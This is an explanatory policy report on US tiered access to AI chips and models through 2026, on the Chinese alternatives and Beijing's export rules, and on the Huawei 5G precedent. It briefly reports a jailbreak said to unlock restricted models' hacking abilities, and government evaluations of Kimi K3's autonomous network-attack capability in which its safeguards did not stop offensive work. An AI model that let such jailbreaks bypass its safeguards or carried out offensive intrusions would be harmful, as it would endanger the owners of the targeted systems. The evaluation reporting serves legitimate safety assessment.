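# Does tiered access to AI push countries onto rival technology stacks with different safety norms?

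## What is tiered AI access, and who has been cut off from what?

Tiered access to artificial intelligence (AI) means rules or company policies that give some countries, organisations or people more access to AI chips or models than others. Most such rules are American, because American companies design the leading AI chips and develop the strongest closed models, which users can reach only through the servers of the developer or a partner. Since January 2025, the United States has issued and then dropped both a worldwide tier system for chips and a rule requiring a licence before any foreigner could use two particular models, and it has begun to require licences for chips bound for five countries that face no American arms embargo. Companies have also set their own tiers, arguing that some models are too good at hacking to release to everyone.

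Critics argue that restrictions of this kind backfire. They expect third countries (all countries other than the United States and China) that cannot count on American technology to turn to Chinese technology, and then to drift away from shared safety norms, meaning common expectations about testing AI systems, reporting failures and limiting dangerous uses. Either claim could be true without the other, since the first is about how buyers respond to restrictions and the second is about how safety practices change once the world's users have divided.

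### The stack, and what a government can restrict

The technology stack is the set of layers needed to use AI. The bottom layer is chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs). Lawyers and analysts often count them in units of the H100, a GPU made by the American company Nvidia. The next layer is data centres and the cloud companies that rent out computing by the hour. Above that are models, which consist largely of numbers called weights or parameters. Developers set these numbers by running enormous amounts of calculation over text and other data, a process called training. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference. The top layer is applications such as chatbots and coding assistants.

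The layers of an AI stack can come from different countries. A bank in Nairobi can run a Chinese open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download and run, on American chips in a data centre owned by a European company. A country can therefore switch, or replace one country's technology with another's, at one layer without switching at the others.

Governments can restrict chips, model weights, or the use of a running model. These differ in how much access a buyer keeps if the supplying government changes its mind. A buyer cut off from new chips keeps the ones already installed. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without permission, so controls on weights must work before the first copy leaves, and an open-weight model cannot be recalled once released. Access to a running model is the easiest to lose, because the user's software sends requests to the developer's servers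 through an application programming interface (API), which the developer can shut off at once. Rented chips carry a similar risk because the customer holds no hardware and the provider can end the rental.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity* that two countries control about ninety per cent of the world's frontier computing power. (A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.) They argue that access for everyone else is a privilege, which the producing state can withdraw within days, even from an ally. Their paper is about cyber security, where losing a model could mean losing a defence. They concede that the danger lies mostly in the future, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions.

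### The claim as a chain

Written out, the critics' claim runs: restriction, search for alternatives, switching, lock-in, different safety norms. Every arrow in that chain can fail.

Critics fear that restricting access to AI will lead to fragmentation, in which the world's AI users fall into groups whose suppliers, standards or reporting channels do not connect. That outcome depends on a chain of four steps, any of which can fail. A restriction may have no practical effect. A cap of 50,000 chips does not limit a country that wants 5,000, though its government may still take the cap as a warning about where it ranks for access. A country that looks for other suppliers may find nothing worth buying, since what China can supply varies from layer to layer. Lock-in, where past purchases, skills and contracts make it hard to change supplier, is strong for chips because engineers have to rework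 software written for one maker's hardware. It is much weaker for a model behind an API, which a customer can sometimes replace in an afternoon. Safety norms also don't have to come with the product, since a health ministry could run a Chinese model and test it by British methods. If each step had a 70% chance of happening, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the whole chain would hold about a quarter of the time.

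A country that meets a restriction has four broad responses. It can stay with American technology and bargain for better terms. It can hedge by using suppliers from both sides, or by keeping a second one ready, so that neither side can cut it off. It can build its own technology, which is the idea behind sovereign AI, where a state tries to control some layers of its stack itself. Or it can switch to a rival stack. Only switching completes the chain that critics describe. Hedging is easy to mistake for switching because a hedging country is also a customer of Chinese companies.

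Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller powers to combine the first three. They recommend negotiating guarantees of access, running inference on domestic hardware, pooling resources regionally, and keeping open-weight models as a fallback. They do not expect most states to train frontier models, since the cost of keeping pace with the leaders at least doubles every year and may rise as much as 3.5 times. They do not recommend adopting the Chinese stack wholesale.

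### The Diffusion Rule's three tiers

The most elaborate attempt at tiered access was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, released it on 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Export controls legally require suppliers to obtain a government licence before providing a product or technology to foreigners. Earlier chip controls had applied to China and a limited set of other countries. Harithas (2025), an analyst writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), called the Diffusion Rule possibly "the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history".

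The administration wanted the rule to have the opposite effect from the one its critics predict. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave as an aim that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Harithas describes the rule as an equation with competing variables, one of which is the need to stop advanced GPUs from leaking to China through other countries. The rule's supporters and critics both wanted third countries on the American stack, so their dispute is partly an empirical one about whether rationing would keep them there.

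BIS required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, and sorted destinations into tiers by how readily it would grant or waive one. The text of the rule, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), names eighteen favoured allies besides the United States: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Companies based and operating in those places could buy chips without an individual licence once they had certified how they would use them. BIS would presumptively refuse licences for the bottom tier, which held Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the law firm Perkins Coie in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

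All other countries were in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Brazil and 17 of the European Union's 27 members, among them Poland and Portugal. Access depended on both a company's home country and the location of its data centre, so a Polish company's data centre in Germany could not use the licence exemption open to a German company's data centre next door.

BIS capped each middle-tier country at 790 million total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak rate of operations, in trillions per second, multiplied by the number of bits each operation handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap equaled roughly 50,000 H100s.

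The regulation gives each country a single allocation "for the period from 2025 to 2027", although some accounts have described it as a yearly quota. It defines the allocation as a cumulative installed base, so BIS would add up the chips it licensed from the start of 2025, ignore any that had arrived earlier, and refuse further licences once the total reached the cap. BIS's questions and answers for exporters, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also refer to "installed base allocations", and *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, by the law firm Steptoe, reads the cap as running until 2027. The confusion may come from a separate annual allowance in the same rule, which let any one buyer outside the embargoed countries take 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion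 Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* confirms that these orders did not count towards the country's cap.

A country could host more computing power than its cap in two ways. Its government could give Washington suitable assurances and have the allocation doubled, to about 100,000 H100s. It could also host companies that had passed a vetting process, whose allowances were separate from the country's. A vetted company from the middle tier could install 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in a given country in early 2025, rising to just over 5 billion TPP (about 320,000 H100s) by 2027, more than six times the country cap. A vetted company from the top tier could build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries, but it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power inside the top tier and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside it. American companies also had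 to keep at least half in the United States.

To pass vetting, an applicant had to meet several security conditions. One was to show that it had eliminated its dependence on advanced chips from companies based in China or other embargoed places, so an operator who wanted the large allowance could not keep those suppliers as a backup.

The Diffusion Rule also added a control on closed model weights whose training had taken 10^26 operations or more, a threshold quoted in a summary on JD Supra. Exporting these weights to any country required a licence. The top tier was exempt, subject to security requirements, and BIS would by default refuse licences for users based anywhere else. The control did not cover published weights. Closed models were also exempt if their training had used fewer operations than developers would need to match the best published model, so each advance in open-weight models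 would have exempted some closed ones.

The rule still allowed access to running models. Its conditions for vetted companies explicitly permitted API access and the rental of chips for inference, unless Washington placed equivalent restrictions on computing inside the United States. A software company in Warsaw could have kept using the best American models, but the rule limited how many chips Poland could host and whether a Polish company could hold the most advanced closed weights.

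### Withdrawal before the caps applied

The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two main reasons: the rule would have burdened American companies, and it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The second reason is close to the critics' complaint, though the announcement does not predict that the downgraded countries would buy Chinese technology.

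The caps therefore never bound anyone. Any effect the rule had on third countries' choices came from governments expecting the caps for four months, and from what they concluded Washington might try again.

The rule formally remained in effect for another year and a half. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which advises Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce had stopped enforcing the rule but that it was still legally in effect. Commerce confirmed to GAO that it had not yet taken the steps needed to repeal it. Meanwhile, a draft of a possible successor, which would have tied chip exports to investment by the foreign buyers, disappeared from the government's regulatory tracker in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

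The US kept its controls on China itself throughout, easing some and reinforcing others. In January 2026, BIS (2026) eased its policy on mid-range chips such as Nvidia's H200, replacing the presumption of denial for Chinese buyers with case-by-case review. At the end of May, BIS (2026) stressed in guidance for exporters that companies headquartered in China still needed licences for advanced chips wherever they operated.

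### From chips to running models

In the spring of 2026 the restrictions spread to AI models, and a company imposed the first one voluntarily. In April Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, held back a new model called Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Anthropic had reported that the model found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser on its own. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software.

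Glasswing was an access tier that no legal order required. Anthropic chose the members, and everyone else used weaker models. On 9 June Anthropic widened access by launching Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The general public could now use a model close to the top one for most purposes, but only a smaller group could use the top model's full hacking ability.

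Meanwhile, an executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary mechanism for AI companies and officials to work together on the release of frontier models. But on 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department privately tells a single company that it needs a licence for something that would otherwise need none. The letter, which the law firm Mayer Brown analysed in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

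The reported trigger was a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Another American company had told senior officials that researchers could use one to reach the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the technique it had seen amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

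Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and switched both models off for every customer, including Americans, because it could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice. A developer can quickly but only roughly block a country by network address. Blocking by nationality is much harder, because a Canadian engineer in Ohio connects through the same network as her American colleagues and may share a company account with them. Each unlicensed use could have been a violation, so the quickest lawful option was to switch the models off for everyone.

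The Commerce Department based the letter on two legal provisions. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considered both uses novel. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and it had advised industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software on someone else's server is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which implies that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power. The firm also found no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on a rule about military intelligence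 services in particular countries. A customer with employees in Canada soon sued to have the letter set aside.

The breadth of the June letter matters more to the question of rival stacks than the doctrine behind it. The Diffusion Rule had set eighteen allies apart from the rest of the world, but the letter put a British hospital in the same position as a Russian one. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, yet British users lost the model along with everyone else three days after it. Woodward and Rogoyski record that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. Commerce did not publish its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reported speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War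 had designated a supply chain risk in February. Foreign buyers had little basis for judging whether the cutoff reflected a general rule, a one-off decision or a dispute with Anthropic.

On 26 June Lutnick signed a second letter, exempting "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, the current version of the restricted model. Anthropic described the organisations that regained access as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, the model built for the general public. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing it.

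On 26 June OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same terms as the exemption, but without a letter. The model went first to a "small group of trusted partners" whose names OpenAI had shared with the government. Mayer Brown, which does not name the developer, quotes the company's explanation that officials had requested this and that it was a short-term step towards broader availability within weeks. No law compelled OpenAI to stagger the release, but its staff had just seen a competitor lose two models in one evening, so company policy is hard to distinguish from state restriction here.

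### The November 2026 chip rule

The latest measure again restricts access to hardware. Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. In November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule, effective 19 November, to stop customers from getting round the controls through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

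Under the US rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the data centre provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100 chips, and BIS counts data centres that share work as a single network. Operators that were already above this threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Even a data centre in Oslo or São Paulo therefore needs a US licence to keep both its large Chinese customers and its supply of advanced American chips.

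A second part of the rule does name countries. BIS restored older licence requirements for destinations on its lists of concern. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported the five additions together with the new scrutiny of third-party data centres. All five countries had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier. The new rule requires a licence rather than banning sales, and it sets no numerical cap like the one of 2025. But it exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters if the supplier reports the sale. A qualifying American cloud company can therefore receive chips in Kuala Lumpur without the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need. This pushes governments that hope to build their own data centre industries towards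 renting from American companies.

The same rule finally removed most of the Diffusion Rule from the books, including the control on model weights.

### Sorting by country, organisation, nationality and ownership

These measures have sorted people in quite different ways, and the critics' argument fits some of them better than others.

| Measure | What it restricted | How it sorted | Position in early December 2026 |
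|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Chips and closed weights | Country of location and of headquarters | Never enforced; mostly repealed in November 2026 |
| Project Glasswing, April 2026 | Use of Mythos Preview | Organisation, at Anthropic's choice | A company programme with no legal order behind it |
| Letter of 12 June 2026 | Mythos and Fable, including remote use | Nationality | Withdrawn 30 June |
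| Exemption of 26 June 2026 | Use of Mythos 5 | Organisation, from a list of American bodies | Lapsed with the letter |
| GPT-5.6 Sol preview, June 2026 | Early use of the model | Organisation, with names shared with the government | A short-term step, by OpenAI's account |
| November 2026 rule, data centres | Chips serving large Chinese customers | Ownership of the customer | In force |
| November 2026 rule, five countries | Chips | Country, with an exemption for American-owned buyers | In force |

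When access is sorted by country, a minister in Brasília can see which list Brazil is on, negotiate to leave it, or spend public money on an alternative. This is the situation in the critics' causal chain. When access is sorted by organisation, the effect on countries is less visible. A foreign government has no tier to protest about, but a list of trusted partners made up of American infrastructure operators shuts out other countries just as a list of countries would. Sorting by ownership mostly affects Chinese companies. It also affects third countries whose data centre operators would like to serve those companies.

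The mixture also limits what anyone can learn from events so far. A good test of whether restriction causes switching would compare third countries that lost access with similar ones that kept it. The Diffusion Rule divided countries this way but never cut off their access. The June letter cut off access for every country at once, for less than three weeks. The November rule both divides third countries and restricts them, but it has been in force for only sixteen days.

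## What can a country get from China instead, and on what terms?

Restricting access to American AI can push a country onto Chinese AI only if China has something usable to offer. Chinese models are good, cheap and mostly easy to obtain. But China's advanced chips are scarce even at home, and that shortage also holds back its cloud companies abroad.

### Huawei's chips

The main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's GPUs is Huawei's Ascend line. Huawei's September 2025 roadmap lists its best chip of the time, the Ascend 910C, at 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives a TPP of 12,800, against about 15,800 for Nvidia's H100 and about 36,000 for its newer B200. The Ascend 950, planned for 2026, has a TPP of only about 8,000. Huawei compensates by wiring hundreds of chips together. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a system of 384 Ascends outperformed Nvidia's comparable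 rack but drew nearly four times the power. A Gulf state with cheap electricity might accept the extra power use, but a country with regular blackouts would struggle to.

Scarcity is the bigger problem. Jeffrey Kessler, as head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to customers in China. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, which together would have about as much raw computing power as 490,000 H100s. By that measure, exporting all of them would fill fewer than ten of the 50,000-chip caps that the Diffusion Rule set for middle-tier countries. Chinese AI companies, which cannot freely buy Nvidia's best chips, also want Huawei's.

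Huawei had exported few of its Ascend chips by the middle of 2025. That May, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would run 3,000 of them in a national AI project, but her office withdrew the remarks almost at once. In July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered batches in the low thousands to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not closed a sale. Even these offers were small, though Huawei may have sold more since.

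The US government has also made the chips legally risky to use. On 13 May 2025, the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, BIS warned that Huawei had probably used unlicensed American technology to design or make the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. Under US export law, anyone who knowingly uses an item produced in violation of the controls may also be violating them, wherever they are. BIS first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US rules, then softened this to a warning that it might. A bank that clears dollars through New York has to take that risk seriously, but a Russian arms factory already under sanctions has little more to lose. The guidance is therefore probably most effective at deterring third countries that might otherwise have kept Huawei as a second supplier.

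### Chinese clouds abroad

Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent all rent out computing power outside China. Alibaba Cloud has data centres in countries including Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Japan, Germany, Britain, the United Arab Emirates and Mexico. Huawei Cloud has expanded further into Africa and Latin America, with sites serving South Africa, Egypt, Brazil, Chile and Peru. All three companies compete directly with Amazon and Microsoft in storage, databases and ordinary web services.

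Chinese cloud companies find it harder to offer AI computing, because they need a US licence for advanced American chips even abroad. Without one, an Alibaba data centre in Jakarta has to use older Nvidia hardware or Chinese chips. The November rule has also narrowed the companies' option of leasing computing power from a local operator. A country that moves to a Chinese cloud to get more AI computing may therefore end up with less.

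### Models: price, licence and quality

The best-known Chinese models are Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Doubao, Z.ai's GLM, Moonshot's Kimi and those of DeepSeek and MiniMax. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) described GLM-5.2 as close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. In late 2025, for example, DeepSeek's list price was $0.42 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI's was $10 for the same amount from GPT-5. The saving per completed task is smaller when the cheaper model needs more tokens or more attempts.

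Many of these models are open-weight, though the licences differ, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes. DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from the same year, required very large commercial users to display the model's name in their products. Its successor, Kimi K3, also has custom terms, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. These terms would matter little to a health ministry, but a phone company with a hundred million customers would want its lawyers to check them.

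Chinese models trail the frontier in quality, by an amount that depends on the task. *Import AI 465* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, discusses research on this by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyber security, and found a wider gap on some tests than on its narrow cyber tasks. Clark takes this to mean that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones. Anthropic sells closed models, so Clark has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but he also concludes that the overall gap is shrinking, which goes against that interest.

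### The Kimi K3 assessment

The most careful public comparison concerns hacking ability, the capability that led to the American restrictions of 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and a week later AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot did not release the model's weights until after the assessment was published.

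The institutes tested K3 in two ways. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model can get toward turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Its 41 tasks are all based on recent flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt.

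| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Tasks ending in full control of the target program | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, on average |
| Average step reached on the simulated network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network | – | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June, so K3 moved the open-weight frontier forward within weeks, though it stayed well behind the American frontier. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from K3's single complete attack that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Four publicly available closed models had already done this.

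The institutes also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations during the tests. They tested the US models with system-level safeguards switched off, to measure their full capabilities. The scores therefore rank the models' capabilities and don't show how much a customer could get them to do. Nobody tested the options open to a security team in Manila that cannot join Project Glasswing, or to an attacker in the same position, who must choose between K3 and a public US model whose safeguards are on and which may refuse part of the work.

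The institutes called the results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, so that estimate has a wider margin of error than those for the other models. A real company's network would also be harder to get through than the simulated one, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack path built in by its designers. A model that is well behind in hacking could still be adequate for other uses, such as translating court records or answering customers.

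### Mixing the layers

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Microsoft added it to its Azure cloud within days, and Amazon soon offered it too. A Brazilian company could then run a Chinese model on Nvidia chips in an American company's data centre, under a contract with that American company. DeepSeek would not see the Brazilian company's data and could not withdraw the model.

A company that does this replaces an American model but still depends on American hardware, in one respect more than before, because it now has to find the chips to run the model. Kimi K3 has over two trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, the weights alone take up about 1,000 gigabytes, or the memory of 13 H100s. At eight bits, they take up the memory of 25. A government that downloads K3 to avoid relying on American models still needs those chips, and for most buyers the obvious source is Nvidia or an American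 cloud.

Chinese developers share this dependence. Moonshot rents computing power to train its models and gives priority to providers outside China, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), an article based on Reuters reporting. The Chinese stack that critics of tiered access have in mind therefore runs partly on American chips. The idea that countries choose one stack or the other fits 5G networks, where a single company supplies most of the equipment, better than it fits AI in 2026. It would fit AI better if Huawei could supply chips in volume and Chinese developers tuned their models to run best on them.

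### What it costs to change supplier

Suppose a phone company in Indonesia uses an American closed model for its customer-service assistant, keeps its records in an American cloud, and owns 1,000 H100s for fraud detection and speech recognition. It considers moving each layer to a Chinese supplier. The figures below are illustrative. An engineer costs $3,000 a week, an Ascend 910C costs $20,000, and the cloud bill is $200,000 a month.

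| Layer | What the move takes | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Two engineers for four weeks | $24,000 |
| Cloud | Six engineers for half a year, plus two months of paying both providers | $870,000 |
| Chips | 1,234 Ascends to match the H100s on paper, plus ten engineers for a year to rework the software | $26 million |

Switching chips costs about a thousand times as much as switching the model. Most of the four weeks spent switching the model goes to checking that the assistant still gives customers the right answers. Hardware makes up nearly all of the cost of switching chips, so that cost depends heavily on timing. If the H100s were due for replacement anyway, the company would need to buy new chips regardless, and choosing Huawei would add about $1.6 million of software work plus any difference in chip prices and electricity costs.

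So restrictions should affect models fastest, because customers can leave within weeks and return just as quickly. Lock-in is a danger mainly when a country is buying its first large data centre or replacing an old one. Those buyers have little invested in Nvidia's software, but they could turn to Huawei only if it had chips to spare.

### Beijing's own limits on access

A buyer that leaves American suppliers because Washington might cut it off could face the same risk from Beijing. In July 2026 The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that Chinese officials had met over the course of a month with technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Three people familiar with the talks said they were about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, and two of them said the limits could cover open as well as closed models. Officials worried, among other things, that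 Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China. They had not settled the scope of the limits, which might apply only to future models.

One possible design closely resembled tiered access. Legal experts had proposed it at a round table in May, according to a summary in a journal of China's Supreme People's Court. Basic open-source tools would need only a filing, while more advanced ones would need a security review. Developers would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models in China or withhold them from public release.

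On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry published a milder proposal, a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only under licence. The consultation ran until 15 November. One part took effect at once and applies until the final catalogue comes into force. It requires companies to register before they sell or license any listed technology abroad.

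PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes draft Chinese rules that would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents built for settings such as national defence. The rules would also allow export restrictions on models with two trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading capabilities. The draft names no models, but Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the threshold for restrictions.

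How much this matters to a foreign customer depends on how they get the model. *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions* (2026), carried by the Chinese news site Phoenix, sets out the distinctions.

| Route to a restricted Chinese model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software service | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version running on a local device | Outside the controls |
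| Technology already public through open-source release | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | Licence, with automatic approval available |
| Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Licence, with automatic approval available |
| Other deployment on servers abroad | Licence |

The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export, and its early conduct is consistent with that. On 22 October an account linked to the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing (ChinaTechNews.com, *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The same account said that companies can carry on commercialising "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026).

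The draft is less helpful to a government that wants independence from both powers, because the route Beijing leaves most open is the API, which a supplier can shut off immediately. A finance ministry that wanted to run a restricted closed model on its own servers would need the Chinese supplier to obtain an export licence, while renting the same model from a Chinese company's cloud could qualify for automatic approval. Washington's November rule similarly favours American cloud companies in third countries. An automatic licence for open-source releases also gives officials a record of each release and a procedure they could tighten later. A country that has already downloaded K3 would keep it but has no right to the next model.

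Beijing is also starting to favour some foreign countries over others. The ministry promised more help with technology exports between members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a body that President Xi Jinping promoted in Shanghai on 17 July. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) notes that observers view the organization as a rival to American-led efforts. If the promise remains in the final rules, a country's access to some Chinese technology will depend partly on whether it is a member.

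### Slower releases

American chip controls also affect what China can offer. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases of its Kimi models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the company expects the gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. A customer who always runs the newest Kimi would then be using a model averaging six months old instead of three. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly three trillion parameters, in November. Faisal writes that it may now come in the first quarter of 2027 or later, and that Kimi K4 may not arrive until the middle of that year.

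These forecasts come from unnamed people close to the companies, and they combine the effects of two causes. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delays to both the chip rules and tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. The November rule was only a week old when the reports appeared, so it can hardly explain why GLM-5.5 was already late, though it could explain further delay. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap with competitors could be up to nine months.

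Controls on China therefore work against the effect that critics expect from controls on third countries. Brazil has a reason to consider Chinese models if its access to American AI is limited, but chip controls on Chinese developers such as Moonshot make those models older and scarcer. The chip controls matter most to buyers who need frontier models, such as a national cyber agency. A tax office that wants a cheap model to summarise letters can use Chinese weights already in circulation, so a delay to Kimi K4 would not affect it.

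## What decided which countries used Huawei in their 5G networks?

Governments have already had to choose between American wishes and Chinese equipment over 5G, the fifth generation of mobile phone networks. The radio side of a mobile network consists of the base stations and antennas that exchange signals with phones. The core is a much smaller set of computers that identifies customers and routes their calls and data. Most of the money goes on the radio side. Huawei was the largest supplier when 5G arrived, and its main competitors were Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland, Samsung of South Korea and ZTE, also of China.

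In the summer of 2018, the United States and Australia decided to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks, and American officials then pressed other governments to do the same. They argued that the Chinese government could order the company to spy on its customers' traffic or disrupt it. Huawei has always said it could resist such an order. Many governments were willing to exclude Huawei from the core of their networks but hoped to keep its cheaper radio equipment, while the United States insisted on a complete ban. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, warned that the United States might stop sharing intelligence with countries that used Huawei's equipment.

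### Seventy states on a four-point scale

Three years into the US campaign against Huawei, most large economies had not done what Washington asked. *The US Way or Huawei?* (Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen, 2023) is the broadest comparison. It scores the positions of 70 states on 15 October 2021 from 1 (accepts Huawei fully) to 4 (rejects it fully). The sample is the top third of the International Monetary Fund's ranking of countries by economic output, excluding the United States and China.

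| Score | Position | States | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses Huawei without apparent restriction, with 5G running or close to it | 18 | Saudi Arabia, Thailand, South Africa, Hungary |
| 2 | Open to Huawei, with full use likely later | 23 | Brazil, Nigeria, South Korea, Turkey |
| 3 | Substantial legal barriers, a 5G security agreement with Washington, or major operators choosing other suppliers | 23 | Germany, France, India, Vietnam |
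| 4 | Full government ban | 6 | Australia, Japan, Britain, Sweden, Poland, Romania |

To assign the scores, the researchers searched Google News for each country's name together with "Huawei" and "5G", and usually chose three or four reports, mostly from the preceding year. They then compared their scores with published research, which existed mainly for Europe and the richer parts of the Asia-Pacific.

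The researchers used the scores to test three theories of how weaker states behave between two great powers. Political scientist Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory holds that states respond to whichever power threatens them most. It doesn't predict which response they will choose, since a state that fears China might shut Huawei out or might let it in to appease Beijing. To test this theory, the researchers used a state's economic output, military spending and distance from Beijing. Patron-client theory holds that a state that depends on a protector will follow the protector's wishes on how to treat the protector's main adversary. Here they used the number of American troops on the state's soil, the share of its arms imports from the United States, and whether it was an American ally or strategic partner. The third theory, from the economist Albert Hirschman, holds that trade gives the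 less dependent partner leverage over the more dependent one. It predicts that heavy trade with China makes a state more welcoming to Huawei and that heavy trade with America makes it less so.

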